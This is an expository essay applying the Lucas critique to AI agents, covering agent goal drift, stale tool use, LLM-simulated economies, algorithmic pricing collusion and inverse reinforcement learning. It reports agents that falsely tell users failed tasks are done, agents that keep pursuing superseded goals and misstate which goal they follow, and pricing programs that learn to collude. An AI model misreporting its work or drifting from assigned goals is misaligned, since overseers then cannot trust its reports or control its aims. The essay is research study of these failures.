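The method assumes that the model can work out how the smaller tasks fit together. If it can't, a planning failure will look like a lack of effort. The researchers read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. The study used models available in early 2025, so the scores are out of date.

Chance also affects how an agent behaves. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) argues that many agent failures happen on tasks the model can do, because random sampling leads it to make different tool calls in different runs. Ye's DeepSeek results fit this. In 9 of the 16 runs where the working group went from A to B to A to C, the agent made at most a fifth of its final calls to C, while in others it used C almost exclusively. A forecaster who had seen only one run could conclude either that the agent switches to C or that it mostly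 doesn't.

Ye's study is a single preprint, and its simulated tools either always work or always fail. Ye ran each model 16 times without the instruction and 8 times with it. Ye repeated part of the test on a second agent program and found the same differences among three of the models, but with only four runs per model. Six runs of a fifth model, Claude Opus 4.8, resembled those of GPT-5.5, with 1 percent of turns missing C.

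### Telling the agent about the change

Lucas's forecasts applied to people who knew the new regime. Ye's agents had to infer it from failures, so they may have kept using the old tools because they didn't realize anything had changed. To check this, Ye replaced the bare failure message with one saying the tool was temporarily unavailable. GPT-5.5 hedged less, but neither its accuracy nor DeepSeek's changed much. However, each model had only four or five runs, and the word "temporarily" might give an agent a reason to come back to the tool.

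Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Experience Rot* that information about a change is not enough. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. One group of agents completed a task and then got a similar task on the same version. A second group got the similar task on the other version, and a third group did only the final task. If an agent used the old field name, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the field and stored the event without participants.

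When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with up-to-date experience always succeeded, while those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49 percent. The 49 percent is for cases where the tool's definition, sent to the agent with every request, listed the current fields. The agent often wrote "attendees" even though the definition listed "guests". In 347 of 348 failed runs, the agent then told the user that the task was done.

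Announcing the update barely helped. Telling the agent to read the documentation helped only if the instruction came right next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Having the agent check the stored result after each change was effective but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

The household in Lucas's model takes an announced change into account when it decides how much to spend, but an agent that simply copies its last successful tool call doesn't use the announcement at all. To predict that a language-model agent will respond to an announced change, a forecaster needs evidence that the agent consults such information before it acts, not just that the announcement is in its context.

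The agents' failure to check could be a case of rational inattention. When the documentation left out what a number meant (for example, whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest), agents without experience succeeded 63 percent of the time. Agents with current experience succeeded every time, and agents with outdated experience 23 percent of the time. If p is the chance that the service has changed since the agent last used it, relying on experience succeeds with probability

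1 × (1 − p) + 0.23 × p = 1 − 0.77p

This is better than 63 percent as long as p is below about 0.48. Trusting old experience is therefore a good habit where changes are rare and the documentation is poor. But that doesn't explain why agents ignore a field name already in front of them, or show that they weigh the risk. Before acting, they referred to the earlier task about equally often whether or not it was still a good guide.

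### When a means is no longer needed

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents stop pursuing an intermediate goal once it has served its purpose. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with the final goal of minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. The researchers prompted them to maximize profit first, until the fund reached $5 billion, because a larger fund could make bigger environmental investments. After that, the agents had to switch immediately to low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones.

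The agent's prompt described the switch in advance, but the agent got no notice when it was time to switch and had to check the size of the fund with a tool. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase, up to 64 simulated quarters, and then observed the agent for ten more.

They measured *goal drift*, departure from the assigned goal, in two ways. The first compares the share of the available budget that the agent put into suitable stocks with the share in a baseline run, where it had the final goal from the start. If the agent's share is 60 percent and the baseline share is 80 percent, the drift is 0.2. The second compares how much of the portfolio was still in unsuitable stocks at the end of each run.

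In general, the agents drifted more by keeping old holdings than by making wrong purchases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs and drifted only slightly by failing to sell old holdings. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the old ones as the profit phase grew longer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both drifted substantially, GPT-4o mini after just 16 quarters.

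In a harder version of the test, emails and news articles argued for profit after the switch. At the end, the researchers asked each agent which goal it was following, to compare its stated goal with the one it pursued. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini named one in a large majority of runs. Across the four models, those that drifted more also gave more wrong answers, so the agents' statements were a fairly good guide to what they did.

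The drift looks like that of a planner with a cached goal, which keeps seeking profit after profit has stopped serving its purpose. But an agent might also just be continuing the pattern of its earlier actions. Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single word fragment, repeated to fill the same amount of context. Most models then drifted much less, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause.

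They also replaced the agent's past actions with meaningless text and kept the messages it had received. Agents did worse afterwards when the context held more of this text, and the models most prone to drift generally declined most. This suggests that agents copy their own past actions, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies meaningless text isn't pursuing profit, so the result shows how copying can produce drift without a goal.

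### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiments on newer models, mostly from 2025. They reversed the order of the goals, so that the agents minimized emissions first and then had to switch to profit. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models consistently identified when to switch, and most drifted little afterwards. The exceptions were Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently identified the right goal but didn't pursue it fully.

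The gap was wider when a model took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been managing, with GPT-4o mini's record in its context. After a first phase of 32 quarters, most models identified the right goal, but only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. The others put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental ones they had inherited.

Menon and colleagues measure drift by where the money is:

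drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T

S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total. If everything is invested, drift is M/T. Suppose an agent starts with 100 in unsuitable stocks and receives 10 more to invest each quarter. If it buys only suitable stocks and sells nothing, after ten quarters (ignoring growth) it has 100 in each kind, and its drift is 0.5. An observer could find every purchase correct even though half the fund is still invested for the old goal.

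Some of the gap came from misunderstanding the prompt. The researchers compared a prompt that explicitly told agents to use the whole budget, including stocks they already held, with one that left this out. GPT-5-mini drifted under the vaguer prompt but followed the goal consistently under the explicit one. For most other models, the clearer wording made little difference.

In another experiment, after an agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers rewrote the prompt at the top of its context to ask for low emissions, without adding a message about the change. The long record of the agent pursuing profit remained below the new prompt. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched. Messages in the simulation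 were also arguing for profit at the time, so the agents that kept pursuing it faced that pressure as well as the record of their past behavior.

The researchers also gave the models conflicting goals, one from the system prompt and one from the user, to see which they followed. Qwen3-235B was among the best at sticking to the system prompt, yet it drifted badly in several of the trading experiments. So a short test of whether an agent obeys the right instruction doesn't reliably predict whether it will keep doing so after a long history. Taking over another agent's record had a different effect in a version set in a hospital emergency room, so the trading results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

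### Changes that don't make the task harder

An agent may do worse after a change only because its task has become harder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rules this out by altering grid mazes without changing their difficulty. The agent, based on the model GPT-OSS-20B, saw the whole maze as text and moved one square at a time. The researchers reflected or rotated the maze, flipped it along its diagonal, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance, so it doesn't seem to depend on a maze's particular orientation.

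They also gave the agent mazes with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After they removed the door, the agent still picked up the now useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of them past the key, it picked up the key in 67 percent of runs.

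The agent was treating the key as worth having even when it had no use. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from texts about games to associate keys with progress. The prompt's explanation of the key symbol might also have drawn its attention to the key. The effect on results was small in the maze without the door, where the agent still reached the goal in 99 percent of runs.

### Persistence in the context and in the weights

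An agent can keep an old behavior because of text in its context or because of its trained weights. An operator can delete the text but has to retrain the model to change the weights. The simplest test is to start a new conversation with nothing carried over, which Schulz and Scheuber call a *fresh start*. If the behavior disappears, it came from the old context; otherwise it comes from the weights.

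In Xu and colleagues' study, the agents without experience had the same weights as the experienced agents but did much better after a change, so the experienced agents' extra failures came from their context. The weights caused some failures too. When the documentation didn't explain how a calendar numbered its months, agents without experience fell back on a convention from training. They always succeeded if January was month 1, but only 40 percent of the time if it was month 0.

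A fresh start requires withholding the agent's earlier notes and memory files as well as the earlier conversation. Xu and colleagues found the same failure when agents kept their experience in memory files, retrieved notes or saved skills, and the failure got worse with more earlier tasks.

Ye's test lacks this comparison. On the second agent program, DeepSeek never missed the working group while A worked, missed it in 72 percent of turns when B worked and 75 percent when C worked, and never missed it after A started working again. It may have learned to use A and then failed to stop. But it would produce the same numbers if training had left it with a preference for A's names or descriptions. A new session in which only C works would separate the two explanations. If DeepSeek found C there, its history in the original session was causing the misses.

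Giving different models the same record tests how strongly each follows its context. When given GPT-4o mini's record, GPT-5.1 recovered from the drift, while Qwen3-235B continued it. Because the record was the same, the difference came from the weights. Training therefore determines how readily a model copies an old behavior in its context.

A fresh start can show that a behavior is stored in the weights, but not whether the agent acquired it through rewards or could have learned it from a description. To test this, Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*, which is the model as it was before the training in question, with the training history in its context as text. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, reading about the history is enough to produce the behavior. If it doesn't, but can use such a description on another task, the training added something that the description did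 not.

To study compulsive behavior, they propose a devaluation test that combines these comparisons and is modeled on the animal experiments. Two identical copies of an agent learn through rewards which responses earn which outcomes, one training briefly and the other for a long time. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent. As in the mouse experiment, the agent gets no feedback in the final test.

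If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the proposal compares two explanations:

| Explanation | When the agent ignores the devaluation | Does it know which response earns what? | If the experimenter disables the direct link from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak planning | after brief or long training | poorly | it still ignores the devaluation |
| Strong habit | only after long training | yes | it responds to the devaluation again |

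Disabling the link is the most informative part of the test because it changes the network but not the input, so the agent can't produce the result just by continuing a familiar text about habits. Researchers can disable the link only if they can find separate parts of the network for planning and habit. Schulz and Scheuber have not run the test.

The table has no row for a planner with a cached goal. Such an agent would know which response earns the outcome and would still pursue that outcome with the habit link disabled, so it fits neither explanation. A route change would identify it, as in the Left/Right problem, because this planner would switch to the response that now earns the worthless outcome, whereas an agent with a habit would repeat the old response.

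## AI agents in simulated economies and pricing markets

Economists who accept the Lucas critique need a way to predict how people will behave under a regime that nobody has tried. One recent idea is to simulate those people with language models. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, give a model a role with preferences and information, describe a situation and record what it chooses. They argue that such agents are less susceptible to the critique than the agents in older simulations.

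In a conventional *agent-based model*, a simulation of many interacting agents, a programmer writes each agent's decision rule in advance. An agent whose rule is to spend 90 percent of its income will keep doing so after the government announces that a tax cut is temporary. A language model can read the announcement and reason about what it means. Horton and colleagues think this flexibility mitigates the Lucas critique, but they don't test the claim.

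### New wages, old rule

The same paper includes an experiment with a regime change. Forty-three language models each had to hire a dishwasher from two applicants. The one without experience asked for $13 an hour, and the one with a year's experience asked for between $12 and $17. In half the cases, a minimum wage raised every request below $15 to $15. When the prompt gave $12 as the typical wage for the job, the minimum wage raised the average hire's pay by $1.98 and experience by 0.27 years. Without that information, the increases were $1.31 and 0.08 years. The shift toward experienced applicants agrees in direction with an earlier field experiment by Horton, in which employers in an online labor market responded to a minimum wage by hiring more productive workers.

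But an employer with a fixed rule would do much the same. Suppose it pays up to a dollar an hour extra for a year's experience. Without the minimum wage, it hires the experienced applicant in three of the six cases, those where that applicant asks for $12, $13 or $14. With the minimum wage, both applicants ask for $15 in four cases and the experienced one asks for $16 or $17 in the other two, so the employer hires the experienced applicant in five. Average experience rises by 0.33 years and average pay by $2.17, though the rule stays the same. Pay would rise by $1.50 even if the employer chose at random. In Lucas's notation, only x has changed, not θ. The prompt also left out the minimum wage, so the models had no announcement to reason about.

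Even a model that reasons afresh about a new regime may not respond as people would, because people often respond slowly or don't notice the change. In another of the experiments, some models strongly favored whichever option the prompt presented as the status quo, as people tend to, while others barely did. A forecast of how much behavior will change could therefore depend on which model the economist uses.

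A model might also give the right answer because the answer was in its training text, which includes economics papers on minimum wages. Horton and colleagues point out that repeating established findings is useful if the findings are correct. That won't help much with a regime that has no precedent. Horton and colleagues expect simulations to work best in settings that are well represented in text, and they still want human data to confirm the results.

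Horton and colleagues also discuss a model that other researchers had trained on New York taxi routes. It predicted routes accurately, but its implied map of the city left out some streets and invented others, and its predictions became much worse when the researchers introduced detours. Horton and colleagues doubt that the most capable models share this weakness to the same degree. Still, the model's accuracy on the old routes was no evidence of how well it would predict routes with detours. The agents that kept calling broken tools also show that a language model able to reason about a change doesn't always do so.

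### Training the workers and the tax planner together

A simulation can also recompute agents' behavior by training them. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small economy in which four or ten simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planner, also a neural network, sets tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each tax year, and the workers receive equal shares of the revenue. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 time steps each.

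The system has two training loops. The inner loop adjusts the workers' network to raise each worker's utility, which grows with after-tax income and falls with labor. The outer loop adjusts the planner's network to raise a measure of social welfare, given the workers' current behavior. Each change in taxes alters what is best for the workers, and their response alters what is best for the planner, so both networks can easily keep changing without settling.

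Zheng and colleagues dealt with this by training in stages. The workers first learned without taxes, for 50 million steps according to the main text (25 million according to the list of settings). The penalty for labor was phased in gradually, because untrained workers who are penalized for effort and earn little learn to do nothing. Training then continued for a billion steps with taxes. The tax rates were nearly random at first, with a cap of 10 percent that rose over time, and the planner started to optimize them only later.

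The random taxes matter for the Lucas critique because they let the workers' network, which takes the current tax rates as an input, learn an approximation of θ(λ), the function that an economist with data from a single regime can't estimate. After training under many schedules, the network can respond to another schedule of the same kind without further training.

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each income as

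rate = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

G is the weight the planner gives to people above that income, a describes how quickly the number of people falls at higher incomes, and e is the *elasticity*, the sensitivity of income to the tax rate. In a simple economy where everyone decides once and nobody's choice affects anyone else, the trained planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula. In the building economy with four workers, the planner's taxes raised one measure of welfare by 8 percent over the formula's taxes, and the product of equality and productivity by 12 percent. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent.

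These gains are measured against the formula's best result. The researchers tried many values of e and kept the one that produced the most welfare, which was about 3 with four workers. An economist in the simulated economy would have had to estimate e from past incomes and taxes, and an ordinary regression gave about 0.87. If G = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, the formula gives a tax rate of 22 percent with the estimated e and 8 percent with the better value. Much of the mismatch arose because the regression missed how workers affect each other. When the rate in a high bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone, and the incomes of the poorest workers fell even though they paid no tax in that bracket. High earners also learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into low-tax brackets.

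Zheng and colleagues write that their system "does not suffer from the Lucas critique", because its workers adapt to the taxes. This is fair for the simulated workers, but it applies to people only if they have similar aims, costs and options, and the researchers made up those deep parameters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of tax systems depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people responding only in ways the simulation includes. A real taxpayer can also move abroad, for instance. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying the results to any actual economy.

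Recomputing the workers' behavior also takes a lot of computation. If the new regime taxes houses instead of income, the workers' network has no input for the tax, so somebody has to retrain the system. A billion training steps amounts to ten million simulated tax years. The result describes workers who have finished adapting, but a government also needs to know what people will do in the first year or two.

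### Adapting within the prompt

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trained networks with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights never change. In the main setup, a hundred copies of the model play workers who choose how many hours to work each week, and another copy plays the planner. The workers' skills and life stories are based on US census data. All the copies adapt by reading a record of earlier choices and results in their prompts.

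After a change in taxes, the workers' utility rose for about 120 steps and then leveled off, so a planner that revised taxes every 8 steps judged each schedule by the behavior of workers who were still adjusting to it. That planner reached 62 percent of the best achievable welfare, compared with 85 percent when tax years lasted 64 steps and 90 percent when they lasted 128. Longer tax years brought no further gain.

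This is far quicker than a billion steps of training, but it may not be the flexible reasoning that Horton and colleagues had in mind. Lucas's household adjusts its spending as soon as it understands the announcement. These workers can see their tax rate, yet they needed many rounds of trial and error, even with advice in the prompt. One example in the prompt tells the worker that reducing its labor reduced its utility, and that it should therefore work more. A few lines of ordinary code could follow such advice. Karten and colleagues list relying on a single small model as a limitation, and a stronger model might adjust sooner.

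In some runs, the simulated workers vote each year on who should set the taxes. Karten and colleagues say this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can evolve with the economy. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up with about 25 percent less utility. In a society of a hundred, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the new taxes. But the critique concerns how people respond once the rules have changed, and changing the rules more often makes that question more pressing without answering it. The workers' adjustment after each tax change is more relevant evidence than the votes, but nobody has compared it with how real workers adjust.

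In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also cite the critique as a reason to use language models. They simulated the Covid-19 pandemic among 8.4 million New Yorkers by asking GPT-3.5 how each type of resident would behave and then drawing individual decisions from the answers. The prompt gave the resident's age and income, local case numbers, any stimulus payment and the time since the pandemic began. When the researchers added 30 weeks to that time, fewer simulated residents isolated and more became infected.

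The response clearly depends on the prompt, and its direction fits the "pandemic fatigue" that many people felt. Its size is harder to trust, because simulated changes in employment correlated positively with real ones in only three of the city's five boroughs. The full simulation forecast unemployment and infections better than one with hand-written rules. But GPT-3.5's training data may have included accounts of the pandemic, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge, and a forecaster in 2020 would not have had a model trained on such data.

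### What two pricing programs learn from each other

Pricing programs raise the same problem in real business, where the regime a program faces includes its rival's decision rule. Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Timo Klein (2021) showed that simple learning programs can arrive at high prices without being told to collude. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn used Calvano's market to study what happens after training.

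Two sellers set prices at the same time, over and over. If each unit costs 1 to make, seller 1's sales are

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The last 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
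| Seller 1 charges 1.65, seller 2 charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, which economists call a *Nash equilibrium*. They earn the most together at 1.92, but either could gain 0.07 once by undercutting the other. If that sets off a price war at 1.47, the seller loses about 0.12 in each period of the war, so a seller that expects a price war will keep its price up.

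Both programs use Q-learning, a form of the cached action values described earlier. For each possible pair of prices from the last period, each program stores a value for every price it could charge next. With 20 possible prices, there are 400 pairs and 8,000 stored values per program. The programs charge random prices at first and do so less often over time, about half the time after 173,000 periods and 2 percent of the time after a million.

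Eschenbaum and colleagues measured the result with a *collusion index*:

(average profit − Nash profit) / (highest joint profit − Nash profit)

After training, the index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the sellers' costs. To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price to about the Nash level. The other seller's program had learned to punish undercutting, so it cut its price too, and both sellers then gradually returned to the high price.

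### A trained seller meets a stranger

The researchers then took one seller from each of two separately trained pairs and put them in the same market. They froze both sellers' stored values and kept costs and demand as they were in training, so only the rival was new. On average, profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there however long the market ran.

Pairs of pricing programs that had settled on the same high price punished and forgave in different ways. Some returned to that price from any starting point, while others got stuck elsewhere after a disturbance. Each program had *overfitted* by learning replies that suited one particular partner. The pairs' price records could look identical before the programs switched partners.

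In another test, the new rival also had a different cost, and the frozen sellers' collusion index was on average 72 percent lower than in training. The test kept each seller's Nash price and attainable profits the same as before, so the drop didn't come from a less profitable market.

The outcome changed when the programs could go on learning. Even without random price experiments, they soon earned more than Nash profits, and eventually they restored a fairly high level of collusion. A forecast from the same training record therefore has to differ with how the firm redeploys the program:

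| What happens after training | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Both sellers stay with their training partner | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| Frozen sellers meet a new rival | about 0 |
| Frozen sellers meet a new rival with a different cost | 72 percent lower than in training, on average |
| Sellers meet a new rival and go on learning | above 0 at first, fairly high in the end |

The original training took over 2 million periods on average, or nearly four years if prices change once a minute, and relearning was slow too. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that a firm would also lose a lot of money if its program experimented freely on real customers.

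Firms can avoid those losses by training in a simulator, but retraining there doesn't necessarily bring collusion back. If two competing firms each retrain their program against a simulated partner, the retrained programs haven't trained against each other when they meet in the market, so the result for frozen programs applies again. Whether programs collude therefore depends on which partner they trained with as well as whether they were retrained.

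Eschenbaum and colleagues let each pricing program see only its own last price and not its rival's, so the programs had to rely on simpler patterns. At some cost levels, the programs then continued to collude when paired with an unfamiliar rival. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) also found prices that look collusive among programs that ignore their rivals' prices. This is a problem for proposals to prevent collusion by banning programs from reacting to competitors.

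It is unclear how far these results apply to real markets. According to the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and the collusion disappears if the programs keep making enough random experiments. The outcome also depends on the type of rival. In a test described in *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a seller using a neural network exploited one using Q-learning. Relearning may also become faster. The more advanced programs in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) learned collusive pricing much faster than Calvano's, although only in some runs.

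Researchers have also begun to study sellers run by language models (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2025). Such a seller responds to the prices in its context, so freezing its weights doesn't determine how it will price against a new rival. To forecast those prices, an observer would have to run Eschenbaum's test both with and without the old price history in the context.

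## Inferring what stays fixed: goals and beliefs

Lucas's critique came with a remedy, which economists call *structural estimation*. If people's decision rules shift with the regime, an economist can estimate the deep parameters behind those rules and use them to work out which rule would suit people under the new regime. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) describes the usual method for choices that unfold over time, which goes back to John Rust's 1987 work. The economist records how often people choose each option in each situation, finds the payoffs that would lead a forward-looking agent to choose that way, changes the environment, and solves the agent's problem again. The economist must also assume a distribution for the unobserved influences on each choice, and an error in that assumption distorts both the estimated payoffs and the forecast.

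AI researchers have a close counterpart called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every step an agent can take, and looks for a decision rule that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behavior and looks for a reward function that would produce it. With that function, an observer can work out the best behavior in a regime the agent has never faced.

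### Two explanations for going Left

Take the agent that always goes Left, through room A to T1, when it could go Right, through room B to T2. Suppose the observer doesn't know what it values and considers two reward functions. Under the first, the agent gets 4 for reaching T1 and 2 for reaching T2, by whatever route. Under the second, it gets 4 for going Left and 2 for going Right, wherever they lead. Both fit the record perfectly, and a longer record wouldn't help. They disagree once the experimenter swaps the exits:

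| What the agent values | Left and Right before the swap | Left and Right after the swap | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcomes | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 | Right |
| The actions | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | Left |

A purchasing agent could well have a reward function like the second one, even though it may look contrived. The agent might order from A because it wants A's parts, or because its owner promised A steady business. If the parts move to B's shop, an agent that wants the parts will order from B, while an agent keeping the promise will still order from A.

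Seeing the agent go Left after the swap wouldn't settle the question either, because the agent with cached action values also goes Left. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes inverse reinforcement learning as inverting a model of how the agent plans. An observer who wrongly assumes that the cached-value agent plans will conclude that it likes going Left. The observer will predict its next move correctly, but will be surprised when a few random trips Right are enough to make it switch.

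### Which rewards behavior can't tell apart

Mathematicians can describe exactly which reward functions an observer will confuse. One large family comes from *potential shaping*. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, with zero for situations where the task ends, and change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent receives Φ(A) in advance when it enters room A and pays it back when it leaves, so the additions cancel along every path, apart from a constant that depends only on where the agent starts. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which behavior is best, in any environment.

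In the Left/Right problem, let Φ(A) = 4, Φ(B) = 2, and Φ = 0 everywhere else, with no discounting. We get the table by taking the reward function that rewards outcomes, applying the shaping, and then setting to zero the rewards for the two exits that didn't exist under the old routes.

| Step | Pays for outcomes | After shaping | Unused exits set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
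| Right, into B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| From A to T1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| From B to T2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| From A to T2 (only after the swap) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| From B to T1 (only after the swap) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Shaping moves the reward from the end of the trip to the start, but the forecast stays correct. After the swap, Left is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and Right is worth 2 + 2 = 4. The reward function in the last column rewards actions and gives the opposite forecast. It differs from the one in the middle column only on steps that the agent could not take before the swap.

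Skalse and colleagues call this second kind of change *S′-redistribution*. It shifts reward among the places an action might lead, while keeping the action's average reward the same under the old probabilities of reaching each place. Steps that had zero probability don't affect that average, so their rewards can be anything.

How much an observer can learn also depends on how the agent makes mistakes. If it always takes the best action, its choices reveal only which action is best. Now suppose it is *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that it makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. With two options,

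P(Left) = 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap))

where the gap is how much more Left is worth than Right, and β measures the agent's precision. If β is 1 and the agent goes Left 88 percent of the time, the gap is 2. Skalse and colleagues proved that such behavior pins down the reward function except for potential shaping and S′-redistribution, given unlimited data and a known β. If β were really 2, the same 88 percent would mean a gap of only 1.

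They show that some reward function will fit the old behavior perfectly and also produce any chosen list of average rewards for the actions whose consequences have changed in a new environment. An observer can therefore justify almost any forecast about the changed part of the environment, unless something other than behavior narrows down the rewards.

The theorem assumes that a reward can depend on where a step leads. Skalse and colleagues note that S′-redistribution disappears if rewards can depend only on the situation and the action. But that restriction doesn't make the Left/Right forecast reliable, because it still allows both a reward for being at T1 and a reward for going Left.

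Evidence from a second environment would help more. If the observer knows that the agent plans and that the agent has learned of the swap, a single choice after the swap rules out one of the two explanations.

### Forecasts that survive the ambiguity

An observer can predict behavior under a new regime without knowing the true reward function if every reward function that fits the record gives the same forecast. Economists have studied this condition separately from the estimation of payoffs. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) lists a 2021 paper by Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues among the work on it for *dynamic discrete choice*, the type of model that Rust used.

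Some forecasts are the same whether the agent values outcomes or actions. Suppose going Left now carries a fee of 3 and the routes stay the same. Left is then worth 4 − 3 = 1 under either explanation, so both predict Right. More generally, adding the same amount to two reward functions leaves the difference between them unchanged, so if that difference had no effect on behavior under these routes, it still has none.

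The observer must know the fee in the agent's own units. If the agent has always gone Left, the gap could be 2 or 20, and the observer can't tell whether a fee of 3 is enough to make it switch. The forecast also assumes that the agent cares about the fee, which a planner with a cached goal might not.

The effects of proportional changes are harder to forecast because the observer has to know whether the 4 was the value of T1 or of going Left. If T1 becomes half as valuable, an agent that values outcomes becomes indifferent, while one that values going Left keeps going Left.

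A routine step in estimation can decide such a forecast unnoticed. Because choices reveal only differences in payoff, economists often *normalize* by setting the payoff of one option in every situation to zero. Each room in the Left/Right problem has a single exit, so this convention sets the reward for every exit to zero and leaves only a reward for going Left. The economist will then forecast Left after the swap purely because of the convention. The convention is harmless for the fee. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) mentions earlier work on how normalizations limit what economists can learn about preferences.

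The same paper cites Rust's 1994 result that economists can't infer how much people discount the future from their choices alone, without adding further restrictions. Suppose an agent takes 4 now rather than wait one period for an outcome that the economist values at 5. The agent may discount the future by more than a fifth, or it may be patient and think the later outcome is worth less than 4. Removing the wait would change the agent's choice only in the first case.

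Economists can sometimes get a useful answer without settling on one set of payoffs. They impose restrictions they find plausible, such as ruling out negative payoffs, and compute the range of forecasts that remains. A wide range at least shows that the record doesn't support a precise forecast.

### Trying the recipe on language models

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) applied Lucas's remedy almost literally. They fitted preferences to a model's choices in one game, used those preferences to calculate what it would choose under the rules of another, and compared the forecast with its actual choices.

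The experiments used three open models with 27 to 31 billion parameters. In each game, the model and a scripted partner got 10 tokens a round for up to five rounds, and the prompt stated the rule the partner followed. In the first game, contributing reduced the contributor's own earnings but increased the pair's total. In the second, contributions below a threshold put both players at risk of a loss. In the third, the players drew on a shared stock that could collapse. Choices could also raise or lower an environmental score that earned nobody any tokens.

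The fitted utility had weights for the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the inequality between them, and the environment. Abels and colleagues fitted these together with five ways of falling short of the best choice:

- imprecision in choosing the better option
- discounting of later rounds
- looking only one step ahead
- a tendency to repeat (or avoid) the previous action
- random lapses

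A low contribution could come from selfishness or from failing to think ahead, and an economist who assumes perfect planning would attribute it entirely to selfishness. Fitting all the model's parameters together allows for both explanations, although Abels and colleagues acknowledge that this can't uniquely separate the two.

They gave each model 23 *personas*, which were instructions to care about some combination of the four things. For comparison, they also forecast each game by assuming that the model would follow its persona's instructions perfectly. The forecasts carried over from another game made no use of the instructions, but they usually picked the model's actual choice at least as often as this benchmark, and when they did worse, the difference was small. The carried-over forecasts also gave the observed choices much higher probability, but this is a weaker result because the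 benchmark assumed almost no mistakes, so each mistake lowered its score sharply.

Some fitted preferences were less stable across games. For models given a persona that cared only about the environment, the fitted weight on the environment should have been 1 in every game. It averaged 0.88 in the first game, 0.99 in the second and 0.42 in the third. Either the models' priorities changed with the game or the fitted utility left something out. Either way, the weight wasn't a deep parameter, because it changed with the rules of the game.

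The experiment tested the remedy under favorable conditions, because every episode started in a fresh context with the new rules spelled out. Unlike the agents whose tools changed partway through a task, the models had no earlier behavior in their context to copy. Abels and colleagues also used only one wording for each game and each persona.

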